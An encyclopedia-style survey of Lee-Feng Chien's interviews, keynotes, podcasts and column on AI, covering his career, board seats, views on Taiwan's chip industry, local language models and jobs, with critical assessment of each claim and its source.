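# Lee-Feng Chien's interviews, keynotes and podcasts on AI

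## Who Lee-Feng Chien is and where his views are recorded

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who ran Google's office in Taiwan from 2006 to 2020. Since leaving, he has sat on company boards, coached start-ups and advised the government on the economy. He also often speaks publicly about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect Taiwan's industry, schools and jobs. The surviving records range from a full transcript to an anonymous listener's blog notes, so it matters which record a statement comes from.

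### From language models to Google

Chien took his doctorate at National Taiwan University in 1991 with research on Chinese language models, according to *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025), Taiwan AI Academy's programme note for a conference panel he joined. In a radio interview transcribed in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代* (2023), the host introduced him as the first scholar in Taiwan to write a thesis on large language models. The word "large" is an overstatement, and Chien himself told listeners how small computers were at the time. He was wrong to add that the PC had not come out yet, since IBM sold its first in 1981.

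From 1993 to 2006 he was a researcher at the Institute of Information Science of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, and for part of that time he also taught at National Taiwan University. Taiwan AI Academy says he taught there from 2001. He sits on the board of Appier, a Taiwanese AI software company, whose *Notice of the 7th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2025) dates his professorship from August 2002. Both could be right if he started teaching before he became a professor. In a press release, Appier (2020) called him a former director of the institute. However, *Meet our team* on Appier's website and Taiwan AI Academy's *生成式 AI 開啟的技術與產業革新* (2023), the programme note for an earlier talk, both give "deputy director", so that title is safer. Appier also credits him with more than 100 papers on searching and processing data.

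Google hired him in March 2006 as managing director and first employee in Taiwan, and he stayed fourteen years. According to Appier, the office became the largest research and development centre in Asia, with over 3,000 employees. He said on the radio that he had also been responsible for Google's Chinese-language search worldwide while working from Taiwan. He therefore speaks from experience about how much data a search company holds or what it costs to serve one more language, but as a well-informed outsider about hospitals, schools and tariffs.

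### Boards, start-ups and the government

The list of posts he has taken up since is long. Appier gave all of the following as current in March 2025.

| Organisation | What it does | Chien's post | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appier | AI software for marketing and sales | Outside director | February 2019 (disputed, see below) |
| iKala | AI start-up | Director | February 2020 |
| TWLeap Venture | Venture capital | Partner | March 2022 |
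| Airoha Technology | Chips | Independent director | June 2022 |
| KKday | Travel booking | Independent director | August 2022 |
| Uni-President | Food and retail | Independent director | June 2023 |
| Institute for Information Industry | Technology research and promotion | Director | July 2023 |
| Chunghwa Telecom | Telecommunications | Director | September 2024 |

Simply Wall St (2026), a data site for investors, still listed Chien as a Chunghwa Telecom director in March 2026. He held enough board seats that Appier addressed the matter with its shareholders, telling them that he had explained his workload and that it judged him fully capable of the job.

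Conference programmes sometimes call him a "board director" of Appier and sometimes an "independent director". Both are correct, because he is a director from outside the company's management and Appier has registered him as independent with the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where its shares trade. "Board director" probably comes from the 2023 programme note, which uses one phrase for his roles at Appier and iKala. The headline of Mash's article on the technology news site mashdigi, *Google Taiwan's "No. 1 Employee," Jian Lifeng, joins the board of directors*, also groups the two companies together, and spells Chien's name differently.

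Appier's records conflict on when he joined its board. The company announced his appointment on 11 February 2020, shortly after he retired from Google. In a 2025 notice, it gave the start as February 2019, when he would still have been running Google Taiwan. It also listed six years and two months of service up to March 2025, which is consistent with 2019, so the earlier date is more than a misprint in one line. Neither document explains the difference, but he was on the board by February 2020.

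Chien has held positions in AI companies whose markets he discusses. In the 2023 radio interview he named marketing as one of the first fields that generative AI would change, and Appier sells AI marketing software. He also mentioned Appier, iKala and KKday as start-ups he had helped to expand abroad. According to Appier's dates, he sat on the boards of all three at the time, but the programme introduced him only as Google's former managing director in Taiwan. Listeners would have been better off knowing about the board seats, although these don't make his arguments wrong and the 2025 notice shows no Appier shares under his name.

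His government role is advisory. Taiwan AI Academy calls him a member of the Economic Development Committee of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. The host of a 2026 lecture called him an adviser to it, in a press release that survives as the Central News Agency's *Google台灣區前總經理簡立峰受邀中醫大演講「AI賦能與未來人才」* (2026). The cabinet set up this body in July 2024 to deal with geopolitics, the net-zero transition, AI and other economic questions, and gave it advisory groups with people from industry, government and universities, according to the Executive Yuan's *Economic Development Commission convenes first advisory meeting*. "Adviser" therefore seems more exact, although the cabinet's account of the first advisory meeting, in September 2024, does not name Chien. One group at that meeting discussed a "sovereign AI ecosystem", including Taiwanese databases and language models. Chien had argued publicly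 for Taiwanese models the year before.

### The technology in brief

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It is the technology behind ChatGPT. Chien explained it on the radio in 2023 with the example of guessing the word that follows "today's weather is very". Most people think of "good" or "bad", although the dictionary offers vastly more words, because experience has narrowed the choice. If they first hear that a gale is blowing and rain is pouring down, they guess "bad". A language model makes the same kind of guess using statistics, without anyone teaching it the rules of grammar, and can repeat this word after word until it has written a whole answer. Chien said researchers had not expected it to be able to answer questions.

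"Large" refers to the amount of text, which he described as everything people had ever put online, and to the computing power behind it. In 2023 he estimated that one training run took roughly 10,000 specialised chips and US$10 million, with no guarantee of a good result. The method can also produce false answers, because a probable answer is not always true. When asked for a list of Taiwan's richest people, a model without access to a database may make up the names it lacks.

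Developers usually train a base model on text of every quality, then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it on a smaller and cleaner selection. Users steer the finished model with prompts, the instructions they type. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, which is why it comes up so often in discussions of Taiwan. Chien doubted that Taiwan could build its own base model, but thought it could fine-tune or prompt an existing one into a local model, one that fits Taiwan's language, law, schooling and culture.

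Generative AI is the broader category of systems that produce new material, such as text, pictures, tables or computer code. An AI agent is a language model set up to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, as well as answer questions. A chatbot can explain a patient's medicines when asked, while an agent could follow the patient from day to day and manage the medication, roughly like the "virtual case manager" in Chien's 2026 hospital lecture.

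Taiwan matters a great deal to the hardware behind all of this. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, and other Taiwanese firms supply parts and assemble the servers that hold them. Chien, who has seats on technology boards, said in an interview reported in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *1%使用者擁99%資源?* that the great majority of suppliers for Nvidia's B200 servers are in Taiwan. The number of suppliers is little guide to how the money is divided. Market value is a more recent but indirect measure of Taiwan's share. In July 2026, TechNews' *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大* (2026) put three Taiwanese companies besides TSMC among the world's 150 largest by market value.

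### What each kind of record can show

The transcript of the 2023 radio interview is the best of these records because it preserves the questions along with the answers. It shows that the host brought up the figure of 300 million white-collar jobs, and that Chien insisted AI would affect those jobs, which is different from replacing them. A summary could easily have attributed the figure to him. Transcripts can contain errors, though. This one gives the English for "brain outsourcing" (大腦外包), his phrase for handing over one's thinking, as "brain out boarding", and it is unclear whether he misspoke or the typist misheard.

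Slides also record a speaker's own words, but not the rest of the talk. One line in Chien's *企業AI賦能與未來人才* (2026), a deck on AI in companies and the workers of the future, reads "AI steals 21% of freelance jobs". The deck doesn't show how much he qualified that claim when he spoke, if at all. Slides do show his sources well. This deck credits the slogan "We are all 'Generation AI'!" to Stefania Giannini of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, and gives a link.

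Five months later, "Generation AI" appeared again, this time uncredited, in the press release for his lecture at China Medical University. A publicity writer described it there as making a mighty entrance amid a technological upheaval that shakes the nation's foundations. The same writer likened one of Chien's remarks to the temple drum and bell that rouse people from sleep, and sorted his advice under headings such as "strategic reminder". Much of the substance is probably Chien's, but outside the quotation marks, readers can't tell which sentences are his and which are the host's.

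One way to check whether an idea in the press release is Chien's is to look for it in a better record. The 2023 transcript also includes brain outsourcing and π-shaped talent, his term for people with two fields of deep expertise joined by broad knowledge, so both can safely be attributed to him. The release also compares a skilled AI user to a Pokémon trainer, and Taiwan FactCheck Center had already reported in its headline for the 2025 radio interview that he told people to be trainers.

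Journalists who report Chien's views have no product to sell on his behalf, but they do choose what to keep. TechNews took its account of a July 2026 talk from another magazine, 財訊, so his views passed through two publications before reaching its readers. Fu (2026) wrote up his views in *簡立峰：哆啦A夢在路上，快來了* for the technology magazine BusinessNext. Chien also wrote a column for BusinessNext, *AI人才缺口在哪？* (2026). The argument there is his own, though magazine editors often write the headlines.

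Programme notes and one blog post are weak evidence of what Chien argued. The programme notes give the date, the title and how the organisers presented him, but not what he said. *AI時代 未來人才* (April 2026), a blog post about a lecture he gave in December 2025, reproduces highlights compiled by an unnamed internet user. It is an adequate source for the lecture's date, place and gist, but not for his wording.

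### The appearances

Talks and interviews can't be ranked by citations as scientific papers can, so the appearances below, along with one magazine column, were chosen by their length, the audience they reached and whether they left a record that anyone can look up. The quality of those records varies, and a prominent conference may have left less of a record than a Sunday radio programme.

| Date | Venue | Format | Surviving record |
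|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Taiwan AI Academy conference | Talk on generative AI | Programme note from Taiwan AI Academy |
| 2023 (transcript updated 3 October) | National Education Radio | Interview, also a podcast | Full transcript from Taiwan FactCheck Center |
| 2025 | National Education Radio | Interview, also a podcast | Written report from Taiwan FactCheck Center |
| 9 September 2025 | Taiwan AI Academy conference | Panel on AI policy with two other speakers | Programme note from Taiwan AI Academy |
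| 3 December 2025 | National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, Taipei, with a live relay to Tainan | Lecture | Listener's notes in *AI時代 未來人才* |
| January 2026 | Slides on a National Pingtung University of Science and Technology website | Lecture | Slides by Chien |
| 24 June 2026 | BusinessNext | Magazine article on his views | Article by Fu |
| 25 June 2026 | China Medical University, Taichung | Lecture to medical and teaching staff | Host's press release via the Central News Agency |
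| 21 July 2026 | Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, 50th-anniversary forum | Talk on the AI industry | News report from TechNews |
| 17 October 2026 | BusinessNext | Column under his own name | Text by Chien |

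## Interviews in print, on radio and in podcasts

Chien gave the earliest of these interviews on 28 December 2022, four weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lin and Wu reported it for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES in *Lee-Feng Chien, former Google Taiwan director, on why IC design sector breeds...*. Chien said that AI had leapt ahead in 2022, mostly in language models. People already knew that computers could memorise and calculate, he said, but they grew scared when computers began to recognise objects, and more so when computers could hold a natural conversation. He described ChatGPT as a "firepower display" that was not yet a product but already threatened the big technology companies.

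Chien didn't think ChatGPT would work as a search engine, because its answers were out of date, lacked order and named no sources. That was true in December 2022. OpenAI added web search with links in 2024, so the limits he described were those of an early version rather than permanent limits of language models.

The rest of the interview was about who should start companies. Chien recommended chip designers who had managed projects and were willing to leave their comfort zone. Chip design involves both software and hardware, and designers have to know what the customer's product is for. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know that in the early stages, and it needs far too much capital to be a start-up. Chien named two founders with a chip design background, Jer-Yuan Yan of NextDrive and Vic Shen of Aiello, and said that two out of three such founders succeed.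 He gave no numbers to support the ratio, so it is best read as a coach's impression of the founders he had met.

He was gloomier about software start-ups. Software crosses borders freely, he argued, so a company has to be the best in its market, whereas a hardware supplier can survive by selling a cheaper product. He thought Taiwan's software engineers were good at solving specific problems but weaker at integrating systems, releasing products and marketing them. In later interviews, though, he wants Taiwan to move towards software. He has also continued to advise founders, most recently in BusinessNext's podcast episode *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼？* (2026), on why one-person companies suit Silicon Valley better than Taiwan.

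### Small models for companies

In 新電子's *ChatGPT引領語言對話人機介面新時代* (2023), a September interview in an electronics trade magazine, he predicted that small language models would rise quickly over the next year and help companies use generative AI more deeply. He saw the best opportunities in semiconductors, chip design and smart manufacturing, and thought Taiwan's server makers could find new ways of doing business.

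He explained the reasoning that autumn in a National Education Radio interview, which Taiwan FactCheck Center transcribed. Companies wanted their own models because they feared that data given to ChatGPT might leak, he said, and smaller models would make this feasible. He said this was also why Nvidia was selling so many AI servers directly to businesses. He imagined a "world brain", company brains and brains for each profession. People would choose among them as they now choose apps, and would only need to avoid picking a goldfish brain.

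For factories, Chien was thinking of multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. A user could show such a model a photograph of a hotel room and ask whether a person was lying there and in what condition. Similar questions about a production line would help run a plant.

The forecast about supply was right. The French company Mistral released a small open model later that September, and Google and Microsoft released theirs by the next spring. Neither interview has figures on how much these models helped in factories.

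### "Electronic brains" and learning from use

Chien's best-known line from the radio interview compares two Chinese words for computer. Taiwan's word, 電腦, means "electronic brain", while people in China usually say 計算機, "calculating machine". Chien argued that 計算機 suited the old machines better because they only responded to what they were given, whereas a brain can learn, which computers had only just begun to do. He repeated the idea in his January 2026 slides, *企業AI賦能與未來人才*, which describe the computer as becoming an "electronic brain" that has started to learn.

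Chien used photographs of animals to explain how a neural network learns. A neural network is a web of points joined by lines, and each line has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one point affects the next. The developers show the network a photograph of a panda together with the right answer, and the weights change. Then they show it a dog, and the weights change again. After a hundred million rounds, in his example, the network can classify photographs it has never seen. Training on text works much the same way.

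This is a good explanation for radio, except for his comparison with the human brain. He said the model behind ChatGPT had 175 billion points and lines in total, which was about the brain's capacity. The 175 billion are weights, so they correspond to the brain's connections, and common estimates put those at 100 trillion or more.

The larger problem is his claim that a language model also improves as people use it. He said two hundred million users were teaching ChatGPT, so it learned faster than any of them, though some might have taught it badly and made it more stupid. Taiwan FactCheck Center's shorter write-up of the interview repeats the claim without comment.

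It treats two processes that happen at different times as one. The panda lesson is training, when the developers' software changes the weights. The weights don't change when someone later asks ChatGPT a question. The model uses what the person typed earlier in the conversation, which can look like learning, but this doesn't improve its conversations with other people. Companies may keep users' conversations and train a later version on some of them. Use can improve models this way, but the process is slow, and the company decides what to include.

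Chien's other answers in the same interview fit this account better than his claim does. When the host asked whether each version had to be trained afresh, he said almost always. He also warned listeners not to ask ChatGPT about trains from Taipei to Kaohsiung, because it had learned from old data. If ChatGPT learned from users as they typed, as he claimed, a few of them could have corrected its train times.

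The confusion probably comes from how he described prompting. He presented it as a third stage of building a model, after basic training and fine-tuning. In this stage, people teach the model a method, such as the steps of a recipe, which is like giving it a fishing rod instead of a fish. Developers do train models on examples of good answers, but a user who types the recipe into a chat affects the model's answers only in that chat. Much of ChatGPT's apparent improvement in 2023 came from people writing better prompts.

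### Selling shovels

In the DIGITIMES interview, Chien had already predicted that Taiwan's server and hardware makers would gain from AI's demand for computing. On the radio he said that the whole world was mining for AI and Taiwan was selling the shovels. In the San Francisco gold rush, he said, the shovel sellers were the first to make money, while most miners found nothing. Taiwan had TSMC to make the chips and a full supply chain around it. He said Taiwan had missed much of the smartphone business because it was doing too well from PCs, and that "AI PCs" would give it another chance.

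Chien said that turning Taiwan's lead in hardware into a lead in AI services would take "a little luck", because Taiwan had come late to cloud computing and had little data, having almost no large internet companies. He expected it to mostly apply other people's models. People in Taiwan call TSMC the "sacred mountain that protects the nation", and Chien hoped that AI would add enough mountains to form a range.

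Chien cited Japan as a warning. He said its success before the internet had made its industries sluggish, and as an ageing country with few immigrants, it had no new people to build new ones. He saw Taiwan heading the same way, twenty or thirty years behind. He argued that Taiwan should therefore worry less about AI causing unemployment than about running out of workers, and should use AI to get more done with fewer workers.

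Japan was also the market he recommended. A start-up needs a home market of about 50 million people, he said, or roughly two Taiwans. Japan has five times Taiwan's population and, according to him, ten times its purchasing power, so a tenth of the Japanese market would equal a second Taiwan. That assumes the average Japanese has twice as much to spend as the average Taiwanese. In 2023 income per head was about the same in both countries and Japan's economy was between five and six times as large as Taiwan's, so a start-up would need nearly a fifth of the Japanese market rather than a tenth.

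### Eighty points and 300 million jobs

Chien said that with AI to help everyone, the pass mark rises from 60 out of 100, the usual standard in Taiwanese schools, to 80. A pupil who types in the teacher's question and hands in the answer gets 60, while one who works with the model until it gives an answer that classmates didn't find might get 80. Professional value starts at 81, but a specialist needs 90 because nobody can tell 81 from 80. In Chien's view, only people who like a subject will get that far, and everyone else should learn several subjects, as π-shaped or T-shaped talent.

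The rule describes how decent work stops impressing anyone once a tool makes it easy to produce, which teachers and managers will recognise. The numbers are illustrative, and Chien used them loosely, scoring the computer itself at 80 in one place and its unaided answer at 60 in another. The rule also depends on the machine's score staying the same. He told listeners that ChatGPT could not reason or plan and had no real mathematical ability, and that language covered perhaps a tenth of what people can do. He assumed that machines would not master the rest in his lifetime. By 2026 language models were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades and finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, so a score of 90 no longer keeps a person safely ahead of the machine in those fields.

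Chien said AI would first affect the occupations whose work is most plentiful online. Programmers publish code, marketers publish everything they can, and companies put their customer service on the web. He expected lawyers to earn less from contracts because they bill by the hour, and he thought junior staff who prepare material for doctors and lawyers would suffer more than those who sign it off. He considered jobs safer if they involved a lot of human contact, real tools or work "under the sun".

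The host gave the figure of 300 million white-collar jobs without naming a source, and Chien accepted it. He thought workers who were affected but not replaced might get back 30% of their day. Taiwan FactCheck Center's write-up later attributed the 300 million figure to him.

The figure almost certainly comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They estimated what share of the tasks in each occupation AI could do and added up the shares, so two half-exposed jobs count as one. Because the total combines partial exposure across all kinds of occupations, more than 300 million people would notice some change. It is not an estimate of how many would lose their jobs.

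Chien was less careful with a forecast he chose himself. He said machines wrote 2% of marketing text and would write 30% by 2030. The percentages match a forecast by the research firm Gartner about large companies' outgoing marketing messages, but Gartner gave the year as 2025. He added that 30% of the text could mean 30% fewer job opportunities, though he hoped the loss would be smaller. A few minutes earlier, he had distinguished between the share of text written by machines and the share of work lost.

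### A country that outsources its brain

Chien said he had used the phrase "national brain outsourcing" in a talk to national security officials. He took the idea from philosophers who hold that people lose abilities that technology takes over, as readers may if ChatGPT summarises everything for them. In 2023 his main concern was a whole country getting its answers from abroad. He later applied the idea to pupils and their homework.

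Chien's argument starts with the training data. By his figures, about 70% of what is online is in English and less than 2% is in Chinese, only part of which is in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. A model can answer in any language, but its answers are largely American. Asked what to eat for breakfast, it may suggest a hamburger. It bothered him most that people all over the world were getting the same answer to the same question. He feared that small cultures would fade without anyone intending it.

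He named two fields in which Taiwan needed its own models. One was law, since a driver who follows American rules after an accident in Taiwan "might as well change passports". The other was education. American companies were preparing versions for children, and Khan Academy, a non-profit offering free online lessons, had been testing OpenAI's technology before the public saw ChatGPT. It found that children enjoyed having a tutor at all hours, but that the tutor sometimes made things up or swore, and answered too quickly instead of leading them to the answer. Without an equivalent, Taiwanese children would either learn more slowly or learn in English with American values attached. He hoped to see a Taiwanese education model within three to five years. If it took longer, he saw no point in continuing to try, because learning English would be quicker.

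The legal and cultural arguments are separate. A wrong answer about traffic law comes from missing information, and a foreign model can often get it right if someone supplies the Taiwanese statute with the question. Chien partly conceded this when he said that users who explain that they live in Taiwan get more or less usable answers. Cultural bias is harder to correct this way, because a child doesn't know which assumptions to correct and no one can write a prompt against a bias they haven't noticed. The cultural argument is therefore a better reason to build a local model, though Chien offered no evidence of how strongly a model's outlook influences pupils.

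Taiwan had already begun developing its own language models. In August 2023 the same radio programme interviewed the head of Taiwan Web Service, a cloud company, about its "Formosa" model. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's programme note, the model had 176 billion parameters (weights), about as many as the model behind ChatGPT, and the company aimed it at businesses such as hospitals and law firms that need to keep data private. The company had adapted it from BLOOM, an open model by an international group of researchers. The government's project, TAIDE, released its first model in April 2024, a version of the American company Meta's Llama 2 with further training on Taiwanese material. The team soon released another based on Llama 3.

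Both projects adapted an existing base model, as Chien had advised. Lin and Lu report in *Former Google director sees long-term needs for Taiwan to cultivate large language models* that in a March 2023 talk he doubted Taiwan could soon compete with the international companies, but wanted it to develop the skills. His slogan leaves out a drawback of adaptation. A Taiwanese model based on Llama can be trained on Taiwan's laws and textbooks, but its makers still depend on a foreign company for the next generation. TAIDE is also a general model, so it does not by itself meet his wish for one designed to teach children.

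Lin reports in *DeepMind VP urges Taiwan to prioritize software over LLM training* that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, told a Taiwanese audience in 2025 to put software ahead of training language models. Chi's employer sells the foreign models that Taiwan would then use. Chien also expected Taiwan to make its money from applications, and he wanted local models for the few fields where a wrong or foreign answer does the most harm.

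### Trainers, tariffs and software

When Chien returned to the programme in spring 2025, his emphasis had moved from AI's knowledge to who can use it. "AI gives 1% of people 99% of the opportunities and abilities," he said in the interview, which Taiwan FactCheck Center published on 30 April. He gave the example of a report on American tariffs. A skilled user would have several AI systems compete to write the best draft, have one check another's facts, and make better decisions as a result, while everyone else would fall behind.

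Chien gave no source for the percentages, and the headline changed them slightly, to 1% of users holding 99% of "resources". The example does show how skill with the tools can compound. But *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of some 5,000 customer-service agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant helped novices a great deal and the most experienced agents hardly at all. Those agents all had the same tool for the same narrow job. The gap Chien describes is more plausible where people must choose the tools and the task themselves, as with his tariff report.

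He advised people to become "Pokémon trainers", after the game in which players raise creatures and send them out to compete. Each person should train AI in their own way until it becomes a useful assistant. He also referred to Doraemon, the robot cat in Japanese comics who gives the schoolboy Nobita gadgets but keeps warning him not to rely on them. "Training" here means giving instructions and checking results, which does not change the model's weights. The comparison is still good advice on how to behave, because a trainer stays responsible for how the creature performs. He also thought schools should spend more effort on teamwork. He said Taiwanese people were able individually but often did badly together, and that schools had concentrated on the intellectual work that AI now does best.

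The interview took place while American tariffs were still changing and soon after TSMC announced a further US$100 billion of investment in the United States. Many Taiwanese feared that TSMC, their "sacred mountain", was about to move. Chien thought the investment would make Taiwan better known, as Nokia had done for Finland, and make it easier for Taiwanese companies to buy foreign ones. He also thought they could win orders as the United States cut out Chinese suppliers. Nokia is an uncomfortable comparison, since its phone business collapsed and Finland's economy suffered for years.

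If tariffs on both Taiwan and South-East Asia ended up high, he went on, Taiwanese manufacturers would have to build in America. He saw no reason to object, since Taiwan was short of energy, workers and talent, and factories abroad would ease all of these shortages. He added that people in countries with few children don't go into manufacturing anyway, so Taiwan could move gradually into software and high-end services. As an example, he described TSMC's plant in Nanjing during the pandemic. Engineers could not travel there, so TSMC ran it remotely from Taiwan, and the share of good chips went up. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, called this keeping the brain in Taiwan.

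According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's report, Chien also reassured listeners that the industry would not leave. He said that many suppliers' profit margins were too thin for American costs, that hundreds of thousands of skilled people were in Taiwan, and that in twenty years he had not seen companies move so fast. This is the more convincing part of what he said, but it weakens his point about freeing energy and workers for software, because if most factories stay, they will keep using both.

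The Nanjing story shows only that a chipmaker can control a distant factory with its own software. That is valuable, but the company still earns its money from chips. Selling software to the world is a different business, and Chien himself explained in 2022 that Taiwanese companies struggle at it because they have to be the best in the market and are weak at releasing and marketing products. Tariffs may give these companies a reason to try, but they don't solve either problem.

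## Conference keynotes on Taiwan's industry and AI policy

From 2023 onwards, Chien also spoke at conferences about how Taiwan, which relies on its hardware industry, could earn more from AI than hardware orders alone. Over the next three and a half years, his advice changed from training engineers to building on Taiwan's existing factories.

### People before models

On 22 March 2023, Chien spoke to the Taiwan Internet and E-Commerce Association, where he was honorary vice-chairman. The government had just promised to lay the groundwork for a Taiwanese dialogue system by the end of the year. The chip designer MediaTek had worked with Academia Sinica and an education institute to release a language model for traditional Chinese. Chien didn't expect Taiwan to catch up with the big developers soon, and he thought any benefit from these projects would come in the long run.

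According to Lin and Lu, existing models already handled Chinese, because a model breaks text in any language into tokens, short pieces that it processes in the same way. But nobody could know whether Taiwan would one day need something foreign providers couldn't supply, and specialists in language processing were scarce. This reasoning treats a local model as insurance, unlike the cultural case that Chien made on the radio that autumn. It justifies spending money on a model worse than ChatGPT, provided that the engineers who build it gain the skills and stay.

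He also said that Nvidia wanted to be the Microsoft of AI. Once a company's hardware is good enough, it needs a platform on which other people can write software for it, and Chien thought such platforms carried less risk and higher margins. He said GPUs needed a complete set of programming tools because developers take a long time to learn new technology. That learning time also makes developers reluctant to switch, which has helped Nvidia keep its customers. In 2026 he gave Taiwanese founders similar advice about adding software to hardware.

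### One company's success as a risk

On 13 March 2024, Chien told an AI forum in Taipei that Taiwan was one of the first countries to gain from the AI boom, but largely through TSMC. According to the Taipei Times, he said that computing was moving from CPUs to GPUs, which depend on Taiwan's chips, and that Taiwan's PC makers could sell AI servers. However, TSMC's market value was almost as large as Taiwan's annual GDP, which Chien called "a top risk factor" because the country was relying on a single industry or even a single company.

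His comparison exaggerates the dependence. Market value reflects the profits investors expect from a company over all future years, while GDP counts one year's output. Wu (2025), in *供應鏈．遠上寒山*, a set of economics lecture slides from National Taiwan University, put TSMC at 8% of GDP in 2023. The whole semiconductor industry made up 13%. Information and communications technology, which includes semiconductors, made up 22.4%, up from 5.7% in 1990. Still, 8% is a large share for one company, and it excludes the output of other firms that could not sell their products without TSMC's chips.

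Chien then said that data was the real oil of the century and semiconductors "just a conduit". As evidence he named Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, five of the world's most valuable companies. But market value turned out to be poor support for his point. Apple earns most of its money from devices, TSMC was also in the top ten, and three months later Nvidia, a chip designer, became the most valuable company in the world.

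He was also worried that few people in Taiwan used ChatGPT. He cited a survey in which Americans made up about 11% of its users, followed by people in India, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines. All five countries have far more people than Taiwan. If people in Taiwan had used ChatGPT at the same rate as Americans, they would have made up only about 0.8% of users, so their absence from the top of the list is weak evidence that few of them used it.

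Chien cited a Bloomberg ranking that placed Taiwan 14th of 33 economies for benefiting from AI, ahead of Japan and China, but gave it much lower scores for innovation and for diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. He called this a "knowledge gap" because people had the tools but weren't using them. Although the hardware industry worried him, he thought Taiwan had absorbed AI's impact on workers better than economies with more knowledge-based jobs because it had so much manufacturing.

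### Ethics, security and policy

Chien spoke at the annual conference of Taiwan AI Academy, which trains people to use AI in industry, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2023 he gave an hour-long solo talk on how generative AI was changing technology and industry. In the next two years he joined panels on ethics, security and policy, where he probably gave his view on how far governments should restrain AI. The programme notes don't record his arguments.

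Chien shared the 45-minute panel in 2024 with two computer scientists, Jane Hsu and Yuh-Jye Lee. Its title translates as "AI's balance beam: technical breakthroughs, ethical boundaries and national security". The programme note, Taiwan AI Academy's *AI 的平衡木* (2024), dates it to Saturday 16 September, but 16 September 2024 was a Monday. The date fell on a Saturday in 2023, so the organisers probably reused it from the previous year's website. The exact day is uncertain, but the year looks right because Chien's biography mentions the cabinet's economic committee, which the government set up in July 2024.

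On 9 September 2025 he had 50 minutes with Chun-Jung Su and Jen-Ran Chen on "AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices".

In their reports of his other keynotes, neither Lin and Lu nor the Taipei Times mentions any view of his on regulating AI developers or on the danger of people losing control of AI systems. When he brought up national security in his 2023 radio interview, he was worried about a country getting its answers from foreign models. His warning about TSMC is also about dependence.

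### From building to order to designing systems

Chien discussed Taiwan's hardware companies again on 21 July 2026, at the 50th-anniversary forum of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, a think tank. The other three panellists were the economics minister, the chief technology officer of the server maker Quanta and the chairman of the display maker AUO. Chen (2026) reported the event for a news site in *台經院 50 週年高峰論壇智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣下一個50經濟藍圖*. A press release the next day, the Central News Agency's *台經院50週年論壇 智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣未來經濟藍圖* (2026), used almost the same words. Both are probably based on the think tank's own text, so they count as one account.

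According to Chen, Chien said that Taiwan was changing from an "island of engineers" into an "island of international capital" and had to learn to create more value with its money. Because of its low birth rate, Taiwan would need AI agents, robots and the worldwide network of Taiwanese businesses, managed from a distance. This is a larger version of his 2025 story about TSMC running its Nanjing plant from Taiwan.

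TechNews reported Chien's claim that some Taiwanese manufacturers had become system integrators, which design and assemble whole systems rather than building parts or machines to a customer's order, as contract manufacturers do. For AI, this means fitting processors, networking, power and cooling into racks that work as one computer. Chien expected the change to bring higher gross profit, more service work and a larger supply chain.

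Chien may well be right that integrators earn more money than they did as contract manufacturers, but they keep far less of each dollar of sales than TSMC does. In 2024 Hon Hai, the largest assembler, had a gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of about 6%, while TSMC's was about 56%. An AI server assembler's revenue often includes expensive chips that it buys and passes on, so its gross profit, the money left after direct production costs, can rise even while its gross margin falls.

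TechNews put three other Taiwanese companies among the world's 150 most valuable but didn't name them in its headline. They are most likely Hon Hai, MediaTek and Delta Electronics, which in recent years have usually been the largest after TSMC. Of these, only Hon Hai is a system integrator in the ordinary sense, since MediaTek designs chips and Delta is best known for power supplies and cooling. If so, the ranking is better evidence of a broad hardware boom than of a move to system integration.

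The Fortune Global 500 can't be used to confirm the claim because it ranks companies by revenue. TSMC came 82nd in the 2026 list with US$122 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC breaks into Fortune Global 500 top 100 for first time* (2026). The server maker Wistron rose 298 places, more than any other company, to 198th with US$70 billion. Wistron's revenue is more than half of TSMC's, but Wistron pays a large part of it to suppliers.

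Chien's fellow panellists were less content with hardware. The economics minister said that Taiwan must not let others see it only as a hardware supplier and should extend its strength to data and applications. Quanta's technology chief warned that success in manufacturing easily becomes a habit of thought. The warning carries some weight because Quanta has profited so much from AI servers.

### Many companies, one boom

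Evidence from 2026 eases only part of Chien's worry about relying on one company, by showing that the boom reaches beyond TSMC. 三立新聞網's *大摩AI供應鏈圖譜 台廠點讚30強* (2026) describes Morgan Stanley's map of the AI supply chain, in which 30 Taiwan-listed companies appear among 212 entries and fill all eight places for server manufacturing. Richard Brown's *台灣高度集中的產業聚落優勢* (2026) repeats Nvidia's figure of about 150 Taiwanese partners, with more than 350 factories, behind its Vera Rubin system.

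Taiwan's stock market overtook Britain's in April 2026, when it was worth about US$4.14 trillion, according to Brown (2026) in the opinion piece *Taiwan Surpasses the UK*. Brown disagreed with people who said "It's just TSMC", but they had a point. Multiples.vc (2026), a company data site, valued TSMC at about US$1.8 trillion in July. Although the two figures are three months apart, they suggest that TSMC makes up roughly two fifths of the market.

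Taiwan's dependence on TSMC has grown by Chien's measure. The company's market value was close to a year of Taiwan's GDP when he spoke in 2024, and by July 2026 it was about twice the GDP for 2025. TSMC's share of Taiwan's output has probably risen too, because its revenue grew by about three quarters between 2023 and 2025, much faster than the economy.

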